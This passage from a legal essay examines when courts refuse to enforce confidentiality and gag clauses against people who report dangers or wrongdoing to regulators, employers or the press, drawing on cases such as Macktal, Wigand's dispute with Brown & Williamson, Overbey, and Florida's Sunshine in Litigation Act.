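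In *Fomby-Denson v. Department of the Army* (Federal Circuit, 2001), it was the employer that went to the authorities. Eloise Fomby-Denson worked at an American base in Germany until the Army dismissed her in 1997, partly because it believed she had submitted a forged extension of her tour of duty. She appealed, and in June 1998 the Army agreed to cancel the dismissal and pay her $85,000. Both sides promised to keep the settlement's terms confidential. Less than a month later, the Army's lawyer reported the alleged forgery to the German police and described some of those terms.

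Fomby-Denson asked for an order making the Army withdraw the report. The court found the agreement ambiguous about such reports but did not need to settle its meaning. It raised public policy on its own initiative and held that the agreement would be unenforceable if it did forbid the report. The policy had to be "well defined and dominant", a standard from the Supreme Court's labour cases, and the court found that centuries of decisions against concealing crimes easily met it. The court assumed that no statute or treaty obliged the Army to report, but it would not accept a contract that let the suspect decide whether the police heard about her.

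The Army could also tell the police whatever it reasonably thought they needed, including the settlement's terms. The court said it would intervene only for a clear abuse. But it mattered a great deal who received the information. Two years earlier, in *Pagan v Department of Veterans Affairs*, the same court had held that an agency broke a similar settlement by giving arguably disparaging information to an employee's potential employer.

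The Federal Circuit has since applied the rule to less sympathetic employees. In *Salazar v. Department of Energy*, the court held that a confidentiality term could not stop an agency from reporting a former employee for prosecution. He had overstated his age by four years on his application for early retirement, according to FedSmith (2008), a news site for federal workers.

### Speaking to a regulator before it asks

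Regulators often depend on witnesses who have already settled their own claims. In 1996 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law, was investigating three charges of sexual harassment at the drug company Astra USA. At least eleven employees had signed settlements in which they promised not to file charges with the EEOC, help anyone who did, or discuss the incidents. One former employee told an investigator that she had relevant information but that her settlement prevented her from sharing it. The EEOC contacted ninety employees and only twenty-six replied, although nobody proved that the settlements were the reason.

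In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Astra USA, Inc.* (1996), the First Circuit upheld an interim order that stopped Astra from enforcing the ban in its settlements on helping the EEOC. The court weighed the harm to the agency's investigations against the public interest in settlements. It thought the order would hardly discourage companies from settling, because it did not reopen anyone's settlement.

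Astra argued that the EEOC did not need the order because it could subpoena witnesses. The court rejected the idea that employees should "speak only when spoken to", because that would make investigations slower and more expensive. It also explained that an employee's consent makes no difference. She can sell her own claim for damages but not her right to talk to the EEOC, because that right protects the public.

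The court was less sure about the promise not to file charges. The EEOC cannot investigate without a charge, which is a good reason to refuse enforcement. But employers may be unwilling to pay for a settlement if the employee can file a charge the next day. The EEOC already had three charges, so the judges left the question open. According to Manning (2008), in *EEOC v. Astra U.S.A., Inc.*, Astra later settled the EEOC's lawsuit and agreed to pay $9.85 million to female complainants.

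A California case concerned a customer rather than an employee. Loralynn Halferty had inherited about $200,000. On the advice of Marion Hixon, an agent for the insurer Equitable, she put about $90,000 of it into two property partnerships and a company that Hixon ran. When Halferty wanted her money back, Hixon offered to repay it only if Halferty signed a settlement that barred both of them from revealing the underlying events to anyone, including "any administrative, law enforcement or regulatory agency".

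About six weeks later, Halferty complained to Equitable in writing. Equitable replied that Hixon had done nothing wrong, but then dismissed her. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which regulated brokers under the SEC's supervision, learned of the dismissal, investigated, and barred Hixon from working for any of its members. Hixon sued Halferty for breach of contract, and her estate continued the case after Hixon's death.

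In *Cariveau v Halferty* (2000), the California Court of Appeal refused to enforce the clause. The NASD was a private body, but it made its rules under a federal statute, and the court accepted them as a source of public policy. They required agents to tell their employers about outside business and encouraged investors to report wrongdoing. The estate could offer only the general interest in settling disputes as a reason to enforce the clause, and Halferty's repayment did not depend on the clause. Hixon had also admitted to the NASD that she wanted the clause to hide the sales from it and from Equitable, so the court regarded the clause as misconduct in itself.

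The opinion is mostly about regulators, but Halferty never wrote to one. She wrote to the agent's employer, which had a duty to supervise the agent. Hixon's duty to disclose her sales also made this an easier case than most. The court distinguished a 1990 decision, *Philippine Export v Chuidian*, which upheld a private settlement partly because nobody had a duty to reveal what it kept secret.

### The electrician at Comanche Peak

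Joseph Macktal worked for Brown & Root, a contractor building the Comanche Peak nuclear power plant near Glen Rose, Texas. He led a night crew that checked electrical conduit against the design drawings, and he complained to managers that workers had not followed installation procedures, according to the Administrative Review Board's *Macktal v. Brown and Root, Inc* (1998), the Labor Department's last major ruling in his case. He also visited the company's safety programme six times.

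On 2 January 1986 the company gave him a written report about his absences. He replied that the company was harassing him for raising safety problems, and asked it to relieve him of his duties until federal agencies could resolve the matter. Brown & Root treated this as a resignation and escorted him off the site. He filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department and took his safety concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

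On the day of his hearing that November, the administrative judge encouraged the parties to settle. Macktal agreed to take $35,000, of which his lawyers kept $20,000. He later alleged that the lawyers had threatened to drop him and bill him $12,000 if he refused. He promised in paragraph 3 of the settlement not to testify voluntarily in any court or agency proceeding about the plant's safety, and to take reasonable steps to resist a subpoena. His lawyers promised not to call him as a witness, or to do anything that might encourage someone else to call him.

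The authorities were slow to object. In 1987 the Secretary of Labor asked to see the settlement, but Brown & Root and Macktal's original lawyers refused to hand it over, and the Secretary got a copy only after Macktal hired new lawyers. The NRC knew of the deal and ruled in December 1988 that it did "not see a violation of federal law" (Peterson, 1989, *NRC Knew of whistle-Blower Payment*, *The Washington Post*). By May 1989, a Senate subcommittee was investigating and had found that a second contractor had paid $30,000 to another employee at the plant. The NRC had by then changed its position. It ordered nuclear companies to review their old settlements and tell employees to disregard any term that kept them from reporting safety concerns to the NRC.

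In November 1989 the Secretary held that paragraph 3 was void as against public policy, because the Energy Reorganization Act exists partly to encourage people to report nuclear safety violations. She struck out the paragraph and approved the rest of the settlement, which left Macktal free to testify but ended his retaliation claim. He appealed, and the Fifth Circuit held in *Macktal v. Secretary of Labor* (1991) that she could not approve only part of the settlement. A court can sometimes sever a bad term from a private contract, but the Act allowed the Secretary only to grant relief, deny it, or join a settlement that both parties accepted. She therefore had to approve the whole settlement, including the gag clause, or reject it.

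Brown & Root urged her successor, Robert Reich, to approve the settlement. The company argued that Macktal had already told the agencies everything he knew and that it had waived any right to stop him from talking to the NRC. Reich rejected the settlement in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Macktal v. Brown & Root* (1993). He reasoned that the waiver might not cover reports to other agencies, and that paragraph 3 also protected other companies that might not have waived anything. Above all, he worried that other whistleblowers would see that the government had approved a gag clause but would not know the unusual facts that had made this one harmless.

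Macktal therefore got his hearing but lost. The Administrative Review Board found that a reasonable employer would have read his note as a resignation. It also held that the Act, as the Fifth Circuit then interpreted it, did not protect complaints made only inside the company. But it awarded him legal fees for his successful challenge to paragraph 3. The Board cited *Connecticut Light & Power v Secretary of Labor* (1996), in which another federal appeals court had held that an employer violates the Act merely by offering a settlement that restricts access to courts and agencies.

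The NRC had meanwhile turned its order into a regulation, published in 1990. Under its *Employee protection* rule, no agreement affecting the terms of employment, including a settlement, may "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from protected activity. This includes telling the NRC or the employer about potential violations "or other matters within NRC's regulatory responsibilities". The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, requires its contractors to keep such terms out of their own agreements, according to the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

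Under this rule, nobody has to weigh secrecy against disclosure, because the NRC has already done so. The word "discourage" also covers clauses that no court would enforce but that might still frighten an electrician. In 2011, the SEC adopted a similar rule that forbids companies to impede reports of possible securities violations to its staff. The OpenAI whistleblowers were asking the SEC to enforce rules of this kind.

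### Why these reports were easier to defend

| Case | Who received the information, or would have | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|
| *Lachman* | The owners of the neighbouring oil and gas | Sue for their losses and have the well plugged |
| *Fomby-Denson* | German police and immigration officials | Investigate, refer for prosecution, reconsider her right to stay |
| *Astra* | The EEOC | Investigate harassment across the company and sue |
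| *Cariveau* | The agent's employer and, through it, the NASD | Dismiss the agent; bar her from the industry |
| *Macktal* | The NRC and other bodies hearing evidence on the plant | Withhold or restrict an operating licence |

In every case except *Lachman*, an official body had a legal duty to deal with the kind of wrong that the clause concealed. Congress had already decided that someone should investigate harassment or inspect reactors, and a contract that kept evidence from the investigators would frustrate that decision. This gave the judges a firm basis for their decisions without a theory of the public welfare.

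The companies also lost little that they were entitled to keep. An agency with subpoena power can demand the information whatever the contract says, so no employer can justifiably expect its staff to keep it from a regulator. Reporting to an agency does not disclose the information to competitors, and federal officials who leak trade secrets without authority commit a crime. Officials can also check an allegation before acting on it. A mistaken report to the EEOC may cost a company some legal fees, whereas the same mistake in a newspaper could drive away customers. For these reasons, most of the Restatement's factors favour someone who reports to an agency, even if she signed the agreement willingly.

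### What a carve-out changes

If a gag clause has a carve-out that covers the employee's report, she has not broken her promise and does not need the public-policy defence. Companies have good reason to include a carve-out, since they give up little and it makes the rest of the clause look reasonable. But the carve-out's wording can leave large gaps. Brown & Root's waiver named only the NRC. Astra said it would let employees answer a subpoena but not volunteer information. Hixon's settlement allowed disclosure under a court order, but not by someone who had started the inquiry that led to the order. The terms alleged in the SEC letter about OpenAI would have let employees report only with the company's consent.

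An employee should therefore check whether the carve-out covers every relevant agency and lets her contact one without being asked and without telling the company. She should also check whether it covers documents as well as conversations, because courts treat copied files more strictly.

It is less clear how plainly a company has to explain the carve-out. In 2014 the EEOC sued the pharmacy chain CVS over its standard severance agreement, which included a carve-out. CVS replied that its wording was sufficient and that, if it wasn't, the agreement would be unenforceable but would not violate discrimination law. *An Aggressive Stance on Settlement Agreement Provisions* (Gambardella and Wachter, 2015) reports that the court dismissed the case on procedural grounds because the EEOC had not first tried conciliation. An appeals court affirmed the dismissal later in 2015.

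If CVS's second argument is right, a company risks as little by using a misleading clause as by using an overbroad one that courts will merely narrow. Nuclear employers risk more because even offering such a clause is a violation.

A good carve-out can also weaken the case of an employee who tells someone other than the regulator. If she goes to a newspaper, the company can argue that she was free to inform the regulator and that the public interest required nothing more. A judge may well accept this argument if the regulator had the power to fix the problem and she never contacted it. The argument is less persuasive if she reported the danger and the regulator ignored her. In some cases a carve-out would make no difference. One for Oklahoma's oil regulator would probably not have changed the result in *Lachman*, because the gas belonged to the neighbours and they needed the survey to claim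 it.

Whatever a contract says, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person from liability under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act does not mention liability for breach of contract, so an employee sued for breaking a gag clause might still need the public-policy defence, though the Act would give her strong evidence of what the policy is.

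### Dangerous but lawful conduct

The 2016 Act protects only reports of suspected violations, and most of the court decisions also depend on a suspected violation. The Federal Circuit expressly declined to decide what would happen if the alleged conduct would not have been a crime in the United States. An employee does not have to be right about the law, since the EEOC had proved nothing against Astra when the court protected the witnesses. But if she admits that her employer isn't breaking any rule, she can't rely on the cases about concealed wrongdoing.

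Disclosing a secret to a government official is not always safe, as disputes over federal employees' records show. Agencies sometimes settle a dismissal by promising to give the employee a clean record. According to *Clean Record Settlement Agreements and the Law*, a report by the MSPB, the board that hears federal workers' appeals, the agency may then be unable to tell even a security-clearance investigator about poor conduct, unless the conduct was criminal or the employee has given permission. In one case described in FedSmith's *Breach of Settlement Agreement May Lead to Monetary Damage Award* (2014), officials told a government background investigator about a man's settled dismissal, and he lost his new job. The board found a material breach. These agreements protect one person's career, however, and a judge would probably give much less weight to a company's wish to hide a physical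 danger.

The nuclear rule is a better model for lawful dangers. Because it covers any matter within the NRC's responsibilities, an electrician can report that an approved design is unsafe without accusing anyone of a violation. That breadth makes sense because the NRC can change its requirements. A drug regulator can also lower the permitted dose of a legal additive, but only if it learns that the dose is harmful. A common-law judge could likewise ask whether the agency has authority over the danger, even if no one has broken a rule. She would have fewer precedents than in a case about crime, and the company would have a better chance of winning.

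### When no agency has authority

Some dangers are so new that no agency has power over them. A carve-out for reports to the authorities then does little to help, because no official can act on what the employee reports. The company has a weak argument that she should have used the proper channel, but she also lacks the best evidence of public policy, a statute telling an agency to act. Under the standard in *Fomby-Denson*, a court must find the policy in laws and precedents and not in "general considerations of supposed public interests". A state court that follows the Restatement has more freedom, but few judges will be eager to use it without some guidance from a legislature.

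She could write to a legislative committee, which can hold hearings and change the law, although a carve-out for "government agencies" may not cover legislators. She could also tell a private party that has a legal interest in the information and can use it to stop the harm. For example, Sperry-Sun told the people whose gas was disappearing, and Halferty told the company that supervised her agent.

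An AI researcher may face this problem if her developer's conduct is lawful and no statute names an agency to receive her report. Some AI laws now name one. If a hospital's diagnostic model misses a particular cancer, she can warn the hospitals that use it, and her position resembles Sperry-Sun's. But she cannot privately warn everyone at risk when the danger is to the general public, as it would be if anyone with an account could get a model's help making a weapon.

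## When the secret is told to the press or the public

People usually warn the general public through a newspaper or a website, and courts have seldom decided whether a gag clause can prevent that. The lawyers Sandra Baron, Hilary Lane and David Schulz wrote in the William & Mary Bill of Rights Journal (1996) that they knew of no reported decision that denied enforcement because an employer had no legitimate reason to hide matters of public concern. Garfield cited their finding two years later as evidence that American courts had barely explored the subject.

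*Lachman* is consistent with the finding, because Sperry-Sun told only the people whose gas was disappearing, and the court relied on the rule about concealed wrongs. Several other decisions rest on other grounds, though they look more like exceptions.

### Jeffrey Wigand's contract

Jeffrey Wigand was vice-president for research and development at Brown & Williamson, a tobacco company in Louisville, Kentucky, until it dismissed him in March 1993. The company later sued him for breaching a confidentiality agreement, and he settled by signing another. The new agreement's confidentiality clause, which Garfield reproduces, covered trade secrets and "any other information acquired by you" through the job. Wigand also promised to make no statement that could reflect negatively on the company or its products. Read literally, this promise barred him from repeating the health warning on a packet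 of the company's cigarettes.

He first went to the government, visiting the office of David Kessler, the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in May 1994 under the code name "Research", according to PBS. The following year, in an interview with the CBS news programme *60 Minutes*, he accused the company of treating its tobacco with chemicals such as ammonia to strengthen the effect of nicotine. In early November 1995 CBS's general counsel, Ellen Kaden, ordered the programme to drop the story before its producer had finished checking it, according to the American Journalism Review.

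Brown & Williamson sued Wigand in Kentucky later that month for breach of contract, theft and fraud, and the judge temporarily barred him from revealing anything more about the company. He was due to testify on 29 November in Mississippi, which was suing tobacco companies over the cost of treating sick smokers. The Mississippi court ordered him to testify anyway, according to Reason's *Tobacco Row* (1996). A Mississippi judge ruled that the Kentucky court had no jurisdiction in his state, while Kentucky's Court of Appeals upheld the gag order, according to The Seattle Times' *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995). Wigand testified and faced a contempt hearing in Kentucky. The Supreme Court later considered a similar conflict between two states' courts in the case of a gagged General Motors engineer.

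In January 1996 *The Wall Street Journal* published Wigand's Mississippi testimony, and CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February. That April, Wigand asked the Kentucky court to declare his contracts unenforceable as against public policy. His motion raised almost the same question that Baron, Lane and Schulz had found unanswered, but no judge ruled on it. Brown & Williamson dropped the lawsuit as part of the settlement the tobacco companies negotiated with state attorneys general in 1997.

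Wigand's case therefore isn't a precedent for either side. The Kentucky orders against him were temporary and didn't settle whether the clause was enforceable. If the motion had gone ahead, he would have had a strong argument under section 178, since cigarettes kill their users and the clause covered far more than any recipe. The company could have answered that he accepted the clause to end a lawsuit, so he knew what he was giving up, and that its additives were trade secrets. By then the *Journal* had printed his main allegations, so ordering him to keep quiet about them would have achieved little, but the company could still have asked for damages.

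### The risk to the journalist

CBS was not a defendant in the Kentucky lawsuit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CBS Rebuts Tobacco Firm Claim*. CBS's lawyers worried about tortious interference with contract, the civil wrong of intentionally and improperly inducing someone to break a contract with someone else. 60 Minutes told viewers that management had feared a lawsuit for billions of dollars.

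A source's public-policy defence does not necessarily protect the journalist. Chasteen (1998), in *In Search of a Smoking Gun*, explains that a contract can support an interference claim even if no court would enforce it against the person who signed it. Wigand could have defeated Brown & Williamson's contract claim, and CBS could still have been liable for persuading him to talk. A news organisation that merely accepts a source's offer is not liable for inducing the breach, but one that seeks the source out may be. Chasteen objects that this rule would protect the press only while it waits for information.

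But a journalist is liable only if the interference was improper, and judges decide this by weighing the journalist's motive and the public interest against the company's interest in its contract. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, inducing a breach may be justified if the contract violates public policy. Chasteen concludes that the press should normally win, and cites a newspaper report that libel specialists knew of no case in which a news organisation had lost. That may partly be because few companies had sued.

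CBS may also have been cautious because its shareholders were about to vote on a $5.4 billion takeover by Westinghouse. Chasteen notes that the general counsel and the president of CBS News each stood to make more than $1 million from stock options if the takeover went through. Dropping the story didn't remove the legal risk, because CBS had already induced any breach when it interviewed Wigand. A broadcast would only have increased the damages.

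The company also tried to use its case against Wigand to get evidence from CBS. It subpoenaed unused footage and testimony from eight employees, including the correspondent Mike Wallace. A New York court quashed the subpoenas, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Court quashes "60 Minutes" subpoenas in tobacco case* (1996). An appeals court agreed because the broadcast already gave the company "ample proof" of what Wigand had said, the Reporters Committee later reported. The ruling protected the journalists, but it relied on evidence the company could use against their source. CBS paid Wigand's legal expenses, but few sources can count on such help.

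### A warning to the next school

A court had already voided a gag clause about a serious danger eight years before Baron, Lane and Schulz wrote, but in that case it was the employer that had promised to keep quiet. Phillip Ginebaugh taught physical education in Parma, Ohio. In 1982 the school board investigated complaints about him and found that he had molested several pupils. It began proceedings to dismiss him, then settled: he resigned, and the board promised not to disclose what it knew.

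When the school district in nearby Lorain was considering Ginebaugh for a job, Parma officials refused to release anything from his sealed file. Lorain hired him. In October 1984 David Smallwood, a member of the Parma board, learned of this, called the president of the Lorain board and told him in confidence why Parma had tried to dismiss Ginebaugh. Lorain took no action, and less than three months later a girl reported that Ginebaugh had touched her legs and propositioned her.

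In *Bowman v. Parma Bd. of Educ.* (1988), a teacher named Ginebaugh sued the Parma school board for breaking its promise not to warn his next district about his pedophilia. His estate continued the case after his death. The Ohio Court of Appeals held that the clause containing the promise was void as against public policy and, more broadly, that such a clause is illegal if it purports to suppress information about a felony.

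*Bowman* is good authority for warning someone who can remove the danger. It is much weaker authority for telling the press, since Smallwood made one private call to the official best placed to act. The estate also filed nothing in the trial court to oppose the board's motion for judgment, so nobody challenged the board's version of the facts.

Other courts have nevertheless cited the case. In *Perricone v Perricone* (2009), the Connecticut Supreme Court did so while listing reasons a court might refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The list also included the importance of the information to public health and safety. But that dispute was about a divorce, and the court enforced the agreement.

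### The Accutane papers

A drug-safety case from Ohio looks more promising for someone who wants to go public. Frank Yoder, a doctor in Columbus, tested the acne drug Accutane on patients for its maker, Hoffmann-La Roche, from about 1977 to 1983. In January 1996 he advertised a sealed-bid auction of his papers, including an unpublished manuscript that called the birth defects caused by the drug a preventable tragedy. The minimum bid was $9.5 million, and he set aside 20 per cent of the net proceeds for preventing birth defects. Roche sued to stop him from selling or circulating about 550 pages that it had sent him or received from him.

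In *Hoffmann-La Roche Inc. v. Yoder* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio ruled for Yoder without weighing secrecy against safety. The judge found that he had never agreed, in writing or orally, to keep anything confidential, so there was no gag clause to void. The only question was whether the papers were trade secrets under Ohio's statute.

Roche lost mainly because it had been careless about secrecy. Its former director of clinical research could not remember discussing confidentiality with Yoder. Only three of the 550 pages were marked "confidential", and Roche had sent the important material to more than 200 people around the country without asking for it back. Yoder had published two articles about the drug before Roche raised any objection. Roche first objected in 1983, soon after he published an article about the drug's possible side effects. Much of the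 information was also already public. Yoder's lawyer had used the Freedom of Information Act to get a test protocol almost identical to one Roche called secret.

One of the disputed documents, a 1982 brochure for researchers, did contain details that had never been published, but Roche lost on that document too because it had not taken reasonable steps to keep the brochure secret. A company that had marked its files, restricted access and required everyone to sign a confidentiality agreement would have had a much better case, however dangerous its product.

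The auction nearly hurt Yoder's case. A trade secret must have economic value, and the judge saw no evidence that anyone would pay anything for the papers. She found that they had value largely because he had put such a high price on them. Someone who publishes a warning for free at least doesn't give the company that evidence of economic value.

Roche kept later Accutane papers out of public view. HarrisMartin's *Court Denies Plaintiffs' Request for Less-Restrictive Protective Order* (2005) reports that James Moody, a federal judge in Florida, ruled that year that documents disclosed in a group of lawsuits over the drug, including those about science and safety, would remain presumptively confidential. The plaintiffs said Accutane increased the risk of suicide. BioSpace's *Acne Drug Memos Kept Secret Despite Suits* reports that their lawyers had wanted to release as many as a million documents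 but could not share them even with federal regulators, although they could ask the judge again if they discovered a matter of public safety. A protective order bound these lawyers, so unlike Yoder they could not publish first and defend themselves afterwards.

### When a city buys silence

Ashley Overbey spoke publicly about a case she had agreed not to discuss, and a federal appeals court ruled in her favour. She had called the Baltimore police to report a burglary, and alleged that the officers who came beat her, tased her and arrested her in her home. She settled her lawsuit for $63,000. The agreement forbade her to discuss the case with the news media and entitled the city to half the money if she did. A former city solicitor said that about 95 per cent of the city's settlements over alleged police misconduct contained a clause like this.

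Before the city approved the payment, *The Baltimore Sun* printed her name, photograph and address, and reported that a city official had called her "hostile". When anonymous readers suggested that she had provoked the police to get money, she replied in the comments that the officers were at fault. The city kept $31,500 of the payment. Her lawyer took his fee, which was based on the original sum, from the rest, leaving her about $11,000.

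In *Overbey v. The Mayor and City Council of Baltimore* (2019), two of the three judges on a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit held the clause void. They treated it as a waiver of Overbey's First Amendment rights. A citizen can waive such rights in a contract with the government, but only knowingly and voluntarily, and a court will not enforce the waiver if doing so would harm a public policy that outweighs the interest in enforcement. This test is easier for the speaker to meet than section 178, which requires the opposing policy to "clearly" outweigh that interest.

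Some of the court's reasons would also help a private employee. The city argued that enforcement would encourage settlements. The judges replied that if this general interest were enough, every settlement would pass and there would be no point in weighing interests. The city also argued that Overbey's silence could do little harm because her complaint was in the public record. The judges disagreed because court papers could not contain everything she knew, particularly about how the city settled her claim. A court might give the same answer to a company that has published a short safety summary and tries to silence the person who ran the tests.

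Baltimore complained that it would be unfair for Overbey to keep money it had paid for her silence. The court found this hard to distinguish from a request to protect "hush money". Judge Quattlebaum dissented, arguing that both public and private parties need to rely on agreements they enter knowingly and voluntarily. A federal court later ordered Baltimore to pay Overbey damages, according to the ACLU of Maryland, whose lawyers represented her.

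But the decision depends heavily on the fact that a government was buying the silence. The judges stressed the danger of letting a government pay its critics to stop talking and then decide for itself whether they have broken the agreement. They expressly excluded cases about confidential government information that a person could see only because she had promised secrecy. They also distinguished *Cohen v Cowles Media* (1991), in which the Supreme Court allowed a man to recover damages from newspapers that had named him as a source after promising not to. There, the state had merely applied its ordinary law of promises to an agreement between private parties.

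A private employer will argue that its gag clause is an agreement of the same kind. An employee can still cite *Overbey* as evidence that the public has a strong interest in open debate, which is how Garfield thinks courts should use constitutional law. The case helps her most if she has only criticised her employer, and little if she has published internal test results, because it did not involve a leak.

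### How much an employee may take

Employees who leak usually rely on documents, because a reporter is unlikely to publish a serious accusation on one person's word. Courts have been much less sympathetic to employees who copy files than to those who only speak, even when the employee meant to give the files to the authorities.

In *JDS Uniphase v Jennings* (2007), a former employee kept company documents in breach of his confidentiality agreement. He relied on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that prohibits retaliation against people who report securities fraud. A federal judge in Virginia held that the Act did not entitle him to take documents and break his contract.

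Mary Cafasso, a scientist at a General Dynamics subsidiary, copied almost eleven gigabytes of files after learning that the company was eliminating her job. The files included trade secrets, lawyers' messages and a patent application that the government had ordered kept secret. She then sued the company, alleging that it had defrauded the government. In *Cafasso v General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held her liable for breach of contract. The court left open whether whistleblowers like her have a public-policy defence, but said that anyone using it would have to explain why they reasonably needed the documents they took. Cafasso couldn't do that, because she had copied far more than her case required.

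Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at BofI, a bank in San Diego, reported suspected wrongdoing to federal regulators and kept copies of bank records. He sued the bank for retaliation in 2015, *The New York Times* reported his allegations, and the bank countersued him over the documents. In *Erhart v BofI* (2017), a federal judge refused to throw out his public-policy defence before trial as it applied to his reports to the government. The judge treated whether he had reasonably needed the records he took as a question of fact.

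Erhart's defence was much weaker for anything he might have given to a newspaper. The Ninth Circuit had held in *Tides v Boeing* (2011) that Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect employees who leak to the media. He therefore couldn't cite that statute to show that public policy favoured disclosures to the press, as he could for reports to regulators.

If an employee has to justify each document she gives to an agency, she will probably have to justify what she gives to a newspaper at least as carefully. A reporter may need one test report to confirm that a product is dangerous, but seldom needs the whole project folder. An employee who describes the danger from memory may still be breaking her promise, but she avoids the separate claims companies bring over copied files, such as theft and misuse of computers. Those claims remain available to the company even when a court refuses to enforce the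 contract.

### Trade-secret liability without a contract

The most important claim that survives a successful public-policy defence is misappropriation of a trade secret. Most states have adopted a version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute. In *Yoder*, the Southern District of Ohio explained that, under Ohio's version, a person misappropriates a trade secret if she discloses it when she knew, or had reason to know, that she learned it in circumstances that created a duty of secrecy. A signed agreement is good evidence of that duty, but an employment relationship can create it without one. A judge might therefore refuse to enforce an overbroad gag clause and still hold the employee liable under the statute for revealing a formula.

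Congress based the Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity for confidential reports of suspected violations on a proposal by Menell, a law professor at Berkeley. In *Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (2017), Menell called the existing public-policy exception "amorphous". An employee who suspected a crime could not be sure she was allowed to show the evidence to anyone. Companies also routinely use the same nondisclosure agreements to protect legitimate secrets. Menell proposed letting her give the evidence under seal to a trusted intermediary, either her lawyer or a government official, who could investigate without revealing the secret to competitors.

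The immunity also covers documents filed in court under seal. Menell wanted nondisclosure agreements to give prominent notice of the immunity, and Congress agreed. An employer that leaves the notice out of an employee's contract cannot recover extra damages or attorney's fees from her under the Act.

These protections do not cover someone who goes to the press, because a newspaper is neither an official nor a lawyer, and its reporters want the information in order to publish it. Menell's compromise makes sense if the intermediary is willing and able to act. He discusses the problem of an intermediary who cannot be trusted, but the case of Lorain's school board shows that even an honest one may do nothing with a warning.

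An employee who tells the press or the public has to rely on a less certain exception. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), another summary by the American Law Institute, recognises in a comment to section 40 that a person may sometimes be privileged to disclose a trade secret. A court is likely to recognise the privilege when the information is relevant to public health or safety, to a crime or tort, or to another matter of substantial public concern. The court should consider what the information is, why the person disclosed it and how she got it.

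This comment is broader than the federal immunity because it requires neither a violation of law nor a confidential recipient. But it is only a comment in a private body's summary, and the Uniform Act does not mention the privilege. A court may doubt that it can add an exception the legislature left out, particularly now that Congress has chosen a narrower one. An employee can reply that Congress guaranteed protection for certain reports but did not make every other disclosure unlawful. Both readings are plausible, and she would take a considerable risk by relying on hers.

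| Claim after a disclosure to the press | Effect of the public-policy defence | Other possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the gag clause | Defeats the claim if it succeeds | A carve-out that covers the disclosure |
| Misappropriation of a trade secret | Does not defeat the claim | The information was not secret or the company did not protect it; the Restatement's privilege for health and safety |
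| Taking or keeping documents | Uncertain, and probably limited to documents she reasonably needed | She disclosed only what she remembered |
| Interference with contract, against the journalist | Does not automatically defeat the claim, but helps to justify the journalist's conduct | The source made the first approach |

Suppose the chemist takes the study of a lawful cough-syrup additive to the drug regulator, hears nothing for a year and then calls a newspaper. She has a reasonable defence to the contract claim, because her silence would leave parents uninformed and the company cannot complain that she bypassed the regulator. The trade-secret claim is more dangerous for her, because if the newspaper posts the whole study, competitors get data that cost millions to produce, and no court order can make the data secret again.

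The chemist could instead tell the reporter which additive worries her, at what dose and in what age group, and withhold her data and methods. This would give parents most of the information they need and reveal much less to competitors. The company might still argue that a bare warning saves its rivals the cost of discovering the problem. A judge who follows the Restatement's comment should reject that argument where children's health is at stake, but the chemist would have to go public before knowing whether her judge would follow it.

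## How Florida's ban on concealing public hazards works

The chemist would have a stronger case in Florida. The state's Sunshine in Litigation Act, section 69.081 of the Florida Statutes, voids contract terms that conceal a public hazard, whether they bar disclosure to a regulator or to a newspaper. It also restricts judges' power to keep a hazard secret through protective orders and other rulings.

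Florida's legislature passed the Sunshine in Litigation Act in 1990, around the time lawmakers in more than 30 states considered similar proposals. The Florida Senate's *Review of the Sunshine in Litigation Act* (2011), a briefing paper for legislators, reports that *The Washington Post* examined sealed lawsuits and confidential settlements in 1988 and concluded that they kept important safety information from the public. Campaigners for openness could expect little help from the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court had held in *Seattle Times v Rhinehart* (1984) that litigants have no constitutional right to publish what they obtain from an opponent under a protective order.

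Florida last amended the Act in 1996. The wording appears in the Florida Senate's *Miscellaneous Procedural Matters* (2024), a chapter of the state code that covers legislation up to a special session in 2025. The newer edition, *Miscellaneous Procedural Matters* (2026), still lists the section under the same title.

### What the Act covers

Subsection (2) defines a public hazard as an "instrumentality" that "has caused and is likely to cause injury". Its examples include products, devices, procedures and people, and the condition of any of these. The term could therefore cover a car with a weak roof, a surgical technique, or a teacher who molests pupils, like the one in *Bowman*. The definition does not require a violation of the law or a defect in the product.

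Because of the word "and," the definition requires past harm as well as likely future harm. If a company learns from its own tests that a new heater catches fire, but has not yet sold any, it can argue that the heater is not a public hazard.

A case may also depend on how narrowly the judge describes the hazard. The three contaminated batches may not have hurt anyone by the time the chemist emails the hospitals, but medicine with the same contaminant has killed children elsewhere. Describing the hazard broadly, as medicine with that contaminant, seems better because the definition includes the condition of a product, and contamination is a condition. The leading Florida decisions do not settle the point, and a company would certainly argue for the narrower description.

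Subsection (3) bars judges from issuing orders that conceal a hazard, and subsection (4) applies the same prohibition to contracts. Both cover any order or term with the "purpose or effect" of concealment, so a gag clause that conceals a hazard is void even if the company had an innocent reason for writing it. Both also forbid concealing information that could help people avoid injury. For example, a clause that hides the batch numbers of contaminated cough syrup is void even if everyone knows that some of the syrup is contaminated.

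The Act voids only the portion of a contract that conceals a public hazard, and the rest stays in force. An employee therefore keeps her salary, and a settling customer presumably keeps her compensation. The Act does not address whether someone who was paid specifically for her silence must return the money. Subsection (4) also does not require the company to publish anything. It frees an employee to give a warning, but whether her employer must also give one depends on other law.

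A nondisparagement clause can also violate subsection (4) if it stops someone from stating true facts about a danger. A ban on insults is harder to treat as concealment, so the Act may give little help to an employee who only calls her managers reckless.

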